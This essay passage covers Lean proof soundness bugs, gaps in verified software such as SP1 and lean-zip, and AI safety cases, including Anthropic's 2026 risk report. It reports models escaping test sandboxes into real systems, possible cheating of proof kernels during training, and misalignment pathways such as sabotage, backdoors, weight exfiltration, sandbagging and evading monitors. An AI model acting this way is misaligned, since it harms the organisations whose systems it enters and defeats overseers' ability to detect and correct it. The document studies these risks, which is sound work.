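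Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates the danger with a tiny, invalid proof of the theorem. To save time, Lean can compile a calculation and run it directly on the processor, and the kernel then accepts the result without checking it. The security firm found a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function should return an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove that the same text was both empty and not empty, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The editor showed its blue marks, but `#print axioms` listed a fourth axiom from the compiled calculation.

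### Comparator and the second kernel

A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean is reading it. These programs can change what the word "theorem" does, add a theorem without having the kernel check it, or tamper with other files on the computer. The engineer therefore shouldn't build the company's file on her own machine and trust the output.

To use comparator, the engineer first writes the statement she wants proved in a separate file, called the challenge. Comparator builds the company's file in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the proof has the same statement as the challenge, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. The engineer should write the challenge herself. In a discussion of how to design such a tool, Böving (2025) thought that generating challenges automatically from an AI's own files would be an easy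 mistake to make.

Comparator can't make up for a badly chosen challenge. According to Lean's *Comparator* documentation, if the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in, a person or another verifier must always check the answer. For example, if the bank asks for "a definition of a safe payment, and a proof that the guard makes only safe payments", the company can satisfy this by defining a safe payment as any payment the guard makes.

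Comparator also relies on Lean's kernel, and in July 2026 the Lean developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week. Either bug would have let a malicious program prove anything. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), it didn't affect comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the second bug did. Ramana Kumar had used the second bug in an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which relied on an argument that the kernel failed to check in a complicated kind of definition.

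A second kernel helps because a false proof must then exploit a bug in each kernel to pass. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean team's account that the Collatz file also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. The file exploited an unrelated bug there, which nanoda's developers had already fixed, so the engineer needs current versions of both kernels.

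She also needs kernels that don't share the same mistakes. Lean4lean, the kernel written in Lean, is a poor choice. Its developers derived it from the official C++ kernel, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, and it had the Collatz bug too. The arena is a public testing site where Lean users compare kernels. In late November 2026 it ran 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs, and nine checkers accepted at least one. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97.

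Anthropic reported that its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 29,511 theorems, uses only the three standard axioms, and passed both comparator and nanoda. An outsider needs these facts for these steps.

### Reading the guard's theorem

The engineer now knows that the theorem follows from its definitions, and has to find out what it means. Suppose it looks like this, in slightly simplified notation:

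```
theorem daily_limit (requests : List Int)
    (h : ∀ a ∈ requests, a > 0) :
    spent (run guard requests) ≤ 100
```

In words, for every list of requests in a day, if every amount is positive, the guard spends at most £100. The weak point is the hypothesis h, that every amount is positive. The theorem would still hold for a guard that didn't reject negative amounts, even though a fraudster could request minus £50 and then withdraw £150. The engineer should ask what ensures that h is true when the guard is running. If nothing does, the guard could receive negative requests, which the theorem doesn't cover.

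Deleting h may not be enough. She also has to check how "spent" is defined. If the company defined it as the guard's own running total, the theorem is true of the faulty guard even with negative requests. After the fraud, that total is −50 + 150, which is exactly 100. "Spent" should mean the sum of the payments that left the account.

A theorem's hypotheses can also contradict each other. If one requires the day's total to start at 0 and another requires 100, no day satisfies both, so the theorem covers no cases and is true even of a guard that pays out a million pounds. To rule this out, the engineer can look for one ordinary day that satisfies every hypothesis. She can also break the guard on purpose, as the AlphaProof Code team did when it put two old bugs back into Signal. If the theorem can still be proved after she removes the check for negative amounts, it is too weak.

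### lean-zip

The Lean version of zlib described earlier, lean-zip, is a good test of the last step because AI agents had written the program and proved that decompression reverses compression. In April 2026 the blogger at kirancodes.me gave the program to a Claude agent and asked it to find bugs. He first removed the theorems and documentation because the agent might have given up early if it knew the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours.

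The fuzzers found no memory errors in the application code, partly because Lean's type system prevents many such errors even in programs without theorems. They did find two bugs elsewhere, and a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger each.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archives. A ZIP file's header gives the size of the compressed data inside, and lean-zip requested that much memory without first checking the figure against the size of the file. If the header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the program crashed. Nobody had proved anything about this part of the program, and an engineer could have found that gap by listing what the theorems cover and comparing the list with what the program does.

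The other bug was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, because it needs 24 for its own records. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round to 23. The program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into a block of 23 bytes. Testing the compiled program exposed this mistake, but reading the theorems would not have, because Lean's proofs assume that the runtime works.

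The main theorem also covers only the decompression of data that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker's file may not have been compressed that way. The April version was further limited to data smaller than a gigabyte, whereas the June version in the slides from Lean lets the user set the limit. The engineer therefore needs to know which version of the theorem applies to her copy of the program.

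### SP1 Hypercube

In SP1 Hypercube, the errors were in the theorems themselves. SP1, made by Succinct Labs, lets one computer show others that it ran a program correctly, so they don't have to run it again. It records each step of the run as a row of numbers, and each row must satisfy a set of equations called the circuit. If the circuit accepted a wrong row, somebody could "prove" a calculation that never happened, which would be disastrous for a blockchain that handles money.

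In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the security company Nethermind had verified the "correctness" of 62 processor instructions in Lean, using the official description of the RISC-V processor. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) examined the claim for the Ethereum Foundation.

One of the 62 instructions, JALR, makes the processor jump to another place in the program. The processor adds two numbers to get an address, and the RISC-V standard then requires it to set the last binary digit of the sum to zero. For example, 1000 + 1 gives 1001, which becomes 1000. SP1's circuit omitted this step and required the raw sum to be a multiple of 4. 1001 is not a multiple of 4, so SP1 could not handle a program that the standard allows.

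The theorem about JALR assumed that the raw sum is a multiple of 4. The last binary digit of such a number is already zero, so the theorem covered only cases where the missing step makes no difference. Anyone who compared this assumption with the standard could have noticed the problem.

An ordinary test exposed the bug. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 applicable tests in RISC-V's public conformance suite. One failure was for an instruction SP1 had never implemented, and the other was for JALR. Compilers almost never produce jumps of this kind, so few users would have encountered the bug, but an attacker might have used it to crash the system. Succinct fixed it in the next release.

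Gunton doesn't count the bug as a failure of the proofs, because they were meant to show only that the circuit accepts no incorrect rows, and the bug made the circuit reject correct ones. This is fair to the people who wrote the proofs, but a customer who read "correctness" in the announcement would have expected the circuit to accept correct rows too.

Gunton's colleague Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and compare them with the standard. The combined results were much worse than one missing step:

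| Problem | Instructions | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem excludes inputs that the standard allows | JALR | Reading the hypotheses, or conformance tests |
| Two hypotheses contradict each other | SLTI | Looking for a case that satisfies both |
| The proof depends on an unfinished part | LB, LBU, LH, LHU, LW, LWU | Listing the axioms |
| The specification loads one byte instead of two or four | LH, LHU, LW, LWU | Reading the definitions |
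| There is no theorem | LUI, AUIPC, LD | Running comparator on the full list of claims |

Only 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs. Most of the problems were in the proofs, not in SP1. For SLTI, a copying error had left one hypothesis requiring a number to be 0 and another requiring it to be 1. The intended theorem was easy to prove once the error was fixed. Each theorem also covers only one instruction, and the announcement acknowledged that the machinery that joins the steps into a whole run remained unverified.

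Anyone rebuilding the proof would also have had to ask which version of SP1 the circuit came from, because the published files didn't state it. Gunton recommends recording the versions and repeating the proofs after every relevant change. He would also like a few theorems about the whole system instead of dozens of small ones, because readers find it hard to work out what the small ones prove together.

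### The earlier record

Researchers had been testing verified software for years before AI wrote any of it. Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). If two compilers translate the same program and the results behave differently, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

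According to a passage from the paper quoted in *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), CompCert, the verified compiler, was the only compiler with no bugs in its middle end, the part that rearranges a program to make it faster. Early versions did have bugs in the unverified front end, which reads the source text. By early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong translations, even after six years of processor time.

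This is strong evidence for the verified code, but ordinary compilers have since improved. In a later run of a million random programs, neither CompCert nor the unverified compilers GCC and Clang made a mistake. However, a generator produces only certain kinds of program, and CompCert's proof also covers the kinds it never produces.

The results for larger systems were worse. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers, gave clients wrong results or invalidated the verification itself.

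When Jones (2017) posted the paper's summary to a mailing list on system safety, Faria (2017) replied that the summary alone might mislead people, and added a passage on where the bugs were. The bugs were in the specifications, in the auxiliary tools that run the verifier, and in the "shim layer", unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Fonseca's team searched for more than eight months and found none in the verified protocols.

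IronFleet's specification didn't guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once. If a bank used a system with such a specification and the network delivered a payment request twice, the customer might pay twice and the theorem would still hold.

### When AI writes the specification too

The people who verified CompCert and IronFleet spent years thinking about their specifications. AI systems can now write a specification and a proof in days, and the slow part is getting a person to read the definitions.

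Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a project at Succinct in which Claude translated 30 pages of new cryptography into Lean and proved the theorems largely on its own. People spent one to two times as long on the project as on writing the cryptography paper, compared with about ten times as long for formalisation by hand. Most of their time went into the statements and definitions, which needed dozens of revisions. The project also uncovered an error in the cryptography paper.

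Some of Claude's mistakes there were easy to miss. It often swapped "for every" and "there exists", which changes "for every door there is a key that opens it" into "there is a key that opens every door". It also defined attackers who knew less than real ones would, which made the system look more secure than it was. Dalal found no sign of cheating. When a definition accidentally weakened a theorem, Claude still proved the stronger version. Even so, he recommends that people write the definitions themselves and leave only the proofs to AI.

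*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a system that was given a deliberately false statement to translate into Lean, "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51". (The correct answer is 5 × 9 = 45.) The system declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the hypothesis is impossible and the false statement becomes provable. In another experiment the paper cites, 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5 per cent had the intended meaning.

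An AI-written model of a program can also be wrong without anyone noticing. When researchers asked Claude to describe how a database called etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it largely reproduced the textbook algorithm that etcd is based on. The description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, suggest testing the model against the real program, as the researchers behind Claude's Python interpreter did. They also cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. An AI reviewer like the one Hicks used is therefore useful, but it can't replace a person who knows what the program is for.

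Training could make these problems worse. If developers reward a model for every proof that Lean accepts, it gets the same reward for exploiting a kernel bug or weakening a statement as for proving the original statement. Rute wrote in December 2025 that such tricks had been rare so far. The Collatz "disproof" shows that a person with AI assistance can get a false theorem past two kernels, but Kumar did this on purpose to publicize a company that uses a verified proof checker, so it isn't evidence that a model will do the same unprompted.

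Two specialists, Max and Thomas, have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of discussion among experienced Lean users. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, published in September 2026, Max predicts that this will happen within a year. He points out that OpenAI has reported kernel bugs to Lean's developers, and that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of them deliberately or found some because a model cheated during training. He and Thomas worry that a model trained to get past Lean's kernel and the AI companies' monitoring agents could probably also fool many people.

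Thomas expects experts to notice exploits, because they tend to be fragile and Lean offers many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. For instance, if someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz file as ordinary Lean code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. He is less sure that experts would notice misleading definitions. Both men think people should treat a new definition as warily as mathematicians treat a new axiom.

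### Do proofs need review?

Keles argues that the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker need outside review, but the proofs themselves don't. He therefore trusts someone who reports a bug more than someone who reports a verified system, because other people can read a bug report and reproduce the failure, whereas a single mistake in a definition can make a large proof worthless. He adds that the effort of verification used to offer some protection. Researchers staked their reputations on work such as seL4, so others assumed that they hadn't proved something trivial, but nobody can assume this about a proof that an AI system wrote overnight.

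SP1 supports his main point. Its problems were in hypotheses, definitions and missing or unfinished theorems, and none depended on a flaw in Lean's kernel. But "no review" goes slightly too far. Two kernels accepted the Collatz proof, but people who looked at it, and Claude too, could see that it was a cheat. A proof can also reveal that a theorem is weak. If a supposedly difficult result follows in two lines, the hypotheses may contradict each other, and a reader should check them.

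The title of Keles's essay, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is too pessimistic about definitions, which people can test. The bank's engineer can send the same thousand requests to the real guard and to its formal model, and compare the value of "spent" with the money that left a test account. Any difference gives her the kind of bug report that Keles trusts. If there is none, she has evidence about those thousand requests, but she still has to judge whether "spent" means the right thing for other requests.

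## Building a safety case when no proof is available

The bank's engineer now knows what the guard's theorem means, but the bank still has to decide whether to offer the payment agent to its customers. That depends partly on things nobody can prove, such as whether people read the bank's messages. A safety case organizes the reasons for believing such things so that other people can follow and challenge them.

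### From reactors to language models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to 1965, when Britain introduced them for its nuclear industry. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to argue that the plant meets it. A regulator can instead prescribe details, such as the thickness of a pipe, and send inspectors to measure it, but that works badly for a new kind of plant that its operator understands better than the regulator does. Britain extended the requirement for safety cases to offshore oil and gas in 1992, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems also use safety cases.

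The standard definition of a safety case comes from Britain's Ministry of Defence and requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A case for an agent that pays household bills therefore doesn't cover the same agent when a company uses it to pay salaries.

### Claims, arguments, evidence, context and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result or a proof, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. The context is the system, users and conditions the claim is about. A defeater is a reason that, if true, would invalidate one of the steps.

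The case for the payment agent claimed that a fraud will seldom cost a user more than £200. Its parts look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The guard releases at most £100 a day | A proof | The agent finds a card number and pays without the guard |
| The bank tells the user about every payment | Test transactions | The bank stops sending messages during maintenance |
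| Nearly all users read the message within a day and can cancel the agent's access | A trial | People who volunteer for trials read their messages more carefully than others do |

The user cancels the agent's access within a day of the first fraudulent payment. A 24-hour period spans at most two calendar days, and the guard releases at most £100 on each, so the fraudulent payments total at most £200.

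The defeater about volunteers challenges whether the trial's result applies to ordinary customers, not the result itself. Other defeaters challenge the evidence (somebody miscounted the replies) or contradict the claim (last month a customer lost £600). Writing defeaters down beside the claims gives the bank a list of things to investigate. For example, the bank could repeat the trial with customers picked at random.

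Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Feakins and colleagues cite fleet-wide figures showing that, by 2014, three quarters of British military aircraft with safety cases used the notation in some form. They complain that AI researchers sometimes leave out the argument linking the evidence to the claim. In one template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence. If a model has failed 200 hacking exercises, somebody still has to explain why those failures mean it couldn't carry out a real attack.

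### How to build one

The builder first defines the system and its use, then looks for hazards, meaning possible sources of harm. One way to find them is to take each of the agent's actions and ask what would happen if the agent did it wrongly, twice, too late or not at all. For example, paying the electricity bill twice is a nuisance, but not paying it may leave a family without heating.

The builder first tries to remove each hazard. For example, if an agent can't add new payees, a fraudster can't use it to add himself, though the user then has to add each new payee by hand. Where removal isn't practical, the builder makes the harm less likely or less severe, and a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A hazard log records each hazard, what people did about it, and who accepted the remaining risk.

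British law gives that person the rule that risks must be made "as low as reasonably practicable". Suppose fraud costs the agent's users £10,000 a year. A fingerprint check on new payees would cost £15,000 a year and prevent most of the fraud, and telephoning users about every payment would cost £2 million. The bank has to introduce the fingerprint check even though it costs more than it saves, because the bank may reject a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It may reject the telephone calls because their cost is that far out of proportion.

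Feakins and colleagues observe that multiplying probability by severity doesn't work as a measure of risk if the harm is human extinction. If extinction counts as infinitely severe, the risk is infinite however small the probability. An infinite harm would also justify any expense, so the British rule doesn't ease this problem by itself, although they think it helps. British regulators also set an upper limit, above which they will normally not tolerate a risk whatever it costs to reduce. For a member of the public, the limit is about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. The AI industry has no agreed limit of this kind.

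Once the system is in use, people have to keep the case up to date. If the bank replaces its instant messages with a monthly summary, a fraud could go unnoticed for 31 days, plus a day for the user to read the summary. Those 32 days can overlap 33 calendar days, so the loss could reach £3,300. The conclusion that losses can't exceed £200 would then be wrong, even though the proof about the guard would still be correct.

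Such changes are harder to track in AI systems. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that a company that rents a model may not control when the supplier updates it. The proof about the guard still holds after such an update, but the bank would have to repeat any tests of the model's behavior.

### Four ways to argue that a powerful model is safe

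*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen, 2024) sorts the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into four categories. Such arguments could be used, for example, to support the claim that a model working as a programmer at a bank won't plant code that steals from customers.

The developer may argue that the model is unable to carry out the harmful task. The evidence is that the model fails at easier tasks of the same kind, even with good tools and many attempts. If it fails 300 independent attempts, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate on such tasks is below about 1 per cent. The developer must also rule out sandbagging, or failing on purpose. This is the simplest of the arguments and the first to stop working as models improve. For example, developers can no longer argue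 that the strongest models are unable to break into computers, because OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The next option is control, the argument that safeguards would stop the model even if it tried to cause harm. Experts who know the safeguards test this by acting as a malicious model and measuring how often they get bad code past the reviewers. Proofs are most useful here, because a safeguard with a proof works against any output. The rest of the argument fails when a model can find attacks that the experts can't. The developer may then use a model as the attacker, but that model might not attack as well as it could.

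If the model is able to get past the safeguards, the developer has to argue that it is trustworthy and would not try to. The evidence can include its behaviour in tests and in use, its training, and whatever researchers can work out about its internal reasoning. However, a deceptive model that can tell when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, will behave as well in the test as an honest one. More capable models recognise tests more easily, so the same good results are weaker evidence that they are trustworthy.

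Finally, the developer may defer to AI advisers that judge the model safe. The developer would need a record of their answers to questions that people can check, such as where a flaw has been planted. This record is weaker evidence about their answers to questions too hard for people to check, which are the ones that call for AI advisers. Advisers trained the same way as the model may also share its faults, and the developer needs a separate reason to trust them.

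Clymer and his co-authors expected developers to use these arguments in roughly this order as AI became more powerful. Anthropic combines the first three in its account of its own models.

### Anthropic's argument of August 2026

Anthropic has published arguments of this kind since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* of August 2026 covers Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally, and has a long section on misalignment in high-stakes settings.

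The threat is that a model with extensive access to an organisation's systems uses it, on its own initiative, to tamper with those systems or with decisions, and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. The post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the eight pathways that Anthropic considers:

- holding back effort on safety research in general
- sabotaging particular pieces of safety research
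- hiding backdoors in code for future models to use
- poisoning the training data of future models
- copying its own weights to outside computers and running there
- running undetected on Anthropic's computers
- sabotaging research at other AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the rules Anthropic has written for Claude. Honest mistakes don't count. The misalignment may be known or unknown. It is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of inputs and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

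```
risk = likelihood × harm if it occurs × share of the harm not prevented
```

The post matches the factors to Anthropic's numbered claims as follows:

| Misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since people have observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
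| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm (Claim 4) | See likelihood | Low (Claim 5) |

Most of this table depends on Claim 1, which isn't listed in it. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to monitor and test them. The blogger thezvi summarises the evidence in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In tests, the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising what they do. If the models can't hide misalignment, the absence of any observed severe case is good evidence that there isn't one.

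Some invented figures show how much the risk depends on whether models can hide misalignment. Suppose that if they can't, the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment is 1 per cent and safeguards would miss a fifth of the harm, giving 0.2 per cent. If they can, the chance is 20 per cent and safeguards would miss nine tenths, giving 18 per cent. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that models can hide misalignment then gets about 2 per cent overall, nearly all of it from that possibility. thezvi objects to Claim 6 on similar grounds. Pervasive misalignment that is still unknown has already escaped detection, so safeguards that depend on detection have probably failed too.

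Four considerations support Claim 3. Earlier models trained in similar ways showed no severe pervasive misalignment. When Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned, their misaligned behaviour was easy to notice. Anthropic also considers its training unlikely to produce a model that behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards. Finally, its alignment assessment, a large set of behavioural tests, found no sign of this. All four considerations rely on somebody noticing misalignment, so they are not fully independent.

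Part of Claim 5 is a chain of four premises: a model that wants to cause serious harm will have to try many times, many of the attempts will happen where Anthropic monitors, monitors will catch at least one, and people will then stop the rest. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of detection, independently of the others, monitors have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one of 30 attempts. But if the model finds one unmonitored route and uses it every time, the chance is zero.

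### Deduction, measurement and judgement

Most of the eight claims combine some measurement with a judgement about what it implies:

| Step | What it rests on | Could a proof replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the risk into kinds and factors | Deduction from definitions | It is already provable |
| 1. No strong covert capabilities | Measurement, and a judgement that models did their best in the tests | No |
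| 2. Little harm from known misalignment | Judgement about observed incidents | No |
| 3. Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Measurement, and a judgement that the tests would reveal it | No |
| 4. Little harm expected from unknown context-dependent misalignment | Mostly judgement | No |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Measurement of monitors, and a judgement about how models would act | In part: that no action bypasses the log, or that a test network has no route to the internet |
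| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Judgement | In part, by the same proofs |
| 7. The eight pathways are enough | Judgement | No |
| 8. Little risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned | Judgement about difficulty and motives | In part: that only approved data enter training |

Proofs could help only with claims about the ordinary software around the model. The other claims are hard to prove mainly because they have no specification. Nobody can state mathematically what it means for a model to hide something or for a list of dangers to be complete.

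thezvi disputes Claim 7 in particular. Anthropic thought of eight dangers and prepared for those eight, so its success with them says little about a danger it didn't think of. He also finds the threat model too narrow because it concerns harm that a model does on purpose. In his view, most of the damage in the Hugging Face affair was incidental to what OpenAI's models were trying to do.

### From "very low" to "low"

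In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the test's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without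 internet access, and somebody had misconfigured the test environment.

These incidents are weak evidence that Claude wants to harm anyone, because it had been told that the targets weren't real. They are much stronger evidence that Anthropic is slow to detect such behavior, since it took more than six months to find the January case and began looking only because of another company's accident. thezvi therefore doubts that Anthropic would notice if its models were behaving badly, which several of the claims assume.

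A proof would have exposed this mistake before the tests began, because whether a network has any route to the internet is a precise question about its configuration, and software can check every route. It wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's models, because they got out through a flaw in software, and a proof about configuration holds only if that software is correct.

According to thezvi, Anthropic believes that its arguments probably still support a risk rating of "very low", and chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. This is a sensible response to a surprise, since an argument can be wrong in ways that its steps don't reveal. But thezvi notices that "very low" was never consistent with Claim 8, which rates one part of the total risk as "low", because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. If Anthropic meant the two ratings strictly, this is the sort of mistake that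 Rushby thought software could find in a safety argument.

thezvi knows of no strict definition of "low" or "very low" and is himself inclined to say "medium". In June, Anthropic had corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5, a document describing the model and its tests, from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. Without a definition, a reader couldn't have told from the evidence which of the two was the error.

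A more informative correction came three days after Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) in April, when it clarified that its experts had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. The evidence hadn't changed, but it supported a weaker claim than readers might have thought.

### Does the case begin too late?

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without most of the method. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions at every stage of its design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. AI developers tend to start a safety case when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues want hazard analysis to start before training and continue until the model goes out of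 use. Before training, a developer can still leave dangerous material out of the data or reject a design whose reasoning nobody could read.

Feakins and colleagues also find the hazards poorly defined. Clymer and his co-authors consider only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Engineers recognise a badly specified goal as a hazard, and Feakins and colleagues ask whether it counts as a hazard for AI only when the expected damage reaches a billion dollars. An engineer would record it early, partly because small failures can be warning signs of large ones.

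Developers can't trace a model's behaviour to design decisions as engineers can with a jet engine, so their safety cases have to rely more on tests, but this doesn't excuse ignoring the design decisions they do make. Anthropic's August argument partly meets the criticism by discussing how training might have produced misalignment and describing a review that takes place before a model's first use inside the company. However, thezvi reports that this review is brief, consists mostly of discussions among senior people, and relies largely on tests of earlier versions of the model.

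Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with large neural networks, because people have long doubted that these methods are useful even for modest software. The proofs about Signal and 123 open-source libraries have removed much of the doubt about modest software, but the expectation about large networks still looks right.

### Should developers argue for a conclusion at all?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control untrusted AI, would prefer developers to publish risk reports rather than safety cases. A risk report describes the dangers the developer knows about, including incidents and weak safeguards, and lets readers draw their own conclusions. Greenblatt thinks that having to make a case for safety badly affects how people in a company think. Staff who must conclude that a system is safe have a reason to overlook evidence against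 that conclusion.

Feakins and colleagues answer that Greenblatt has described a badly done safety case, which engineers call "paper safety". They argue that a good one gathers evidence about risk from the start, so it should contain everything he wants to see. That is true of an ideal safety case, but Greenblatt's objection is about what companies will do when they want to release a product.

Anthropic calls its document a risk report, and it discloses embarrassing facts that Anthropic could have kept to itself, but it also argues for a conclusion through eight claims. thezvi found several places where Anthropic concedes an objection without changing its conclusion. Greenblatt would expect this of people arguing for a result. But the explicit claims also made it easier for thezvi to say which step he rejected. A developer can keep the advantages of both disclosure and explicit claims by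 publishing the full evidence separately from the argument.

Nancy Leveson, the expert witness in the Therac-25 lawsuits, made a related objection in a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation. People tend to look for evidence that confirms what they set out to show, and to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. She argued that engineers should instead assume a system is unsafe and look for ways it could cause an accident. Her examples included the Nimrod, a British military aircraft whose safety case missed a fatal fire hazard.

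A proof assistant protects its users from part of this bias because its kernel rejects any proof with a missing step, however confident the author is. Safety cases have no equivalent check. Recording defeaters helps, but the people who wrote the case may list only those they can answer. Developers can also ask outsiders to review the case, as Anthropic did with the August section, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

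Clymer and his co-authors suggested a more direct remedy, in which a second team writes a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and the decision-makers read both cases. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally proposed as a replacement for safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. This objection concerns the history of the term and gives no reason to think that a second team would find nothing. At the bank, the team arguing for the payment agent would naturally begin with the proof that it can't spend more than £100 a day. A team told to show that the agent could ruin a customer might begin with the same limit and point out that it could stop the agent from paying her £900 rent.

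## Judging how much confidence a safety case deserves

After both teams at the bank have made their cases, someone has to decide how confident to be in the claim that fraud will rarely cost a user more than £200. Arithmetic can help with parts of that decision, starting with the tests.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose testers give the payment agent 300 invoices and it pays them all correctly. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of n correct payments in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance drops to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. A failure rate above 3/n would therefore produce no failures in n payments less than 5 per cent of the time, so statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. For 300 invoices the bound is 1 per cent. One failure among the 300 would raise it to 1.6 per cent.

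To bring the bound down to one in a million, the bank needs about three million trials without a failure. Even that bound may be too high, because if a million customers each make ten payments a day, a failure rate of one in a million means ten failures every day.

Rushby thought random testing could feasibly measure software failure rates down to about one in 10,000, provided that testers pick each case as often as it comes up in real use. AI developers can run many tests at once, so they can run more trials than that rate requires, but it is harder for them to match how often each case comes up in real use.

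The bound on the failure rate also depends on how reliably the checker catches failures. If it catches only half of them, a clean record of n trials supports a bound of 6/n. If it never catches some kind of failure, the record gives no bound on that kind. Anthropic's first search for security incidents in its own tests missed one of the four cases it eventually found.

### Trials that differ from real use

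The bound of 3/n assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Suppose the bank's 3,000 reported trials consist of 30 attempts at each of 100 invoices. If the agent's success depends mainly on the invoice, the repeats add little evidence, and the bound is closer to 3/100 than to 3/3,000.

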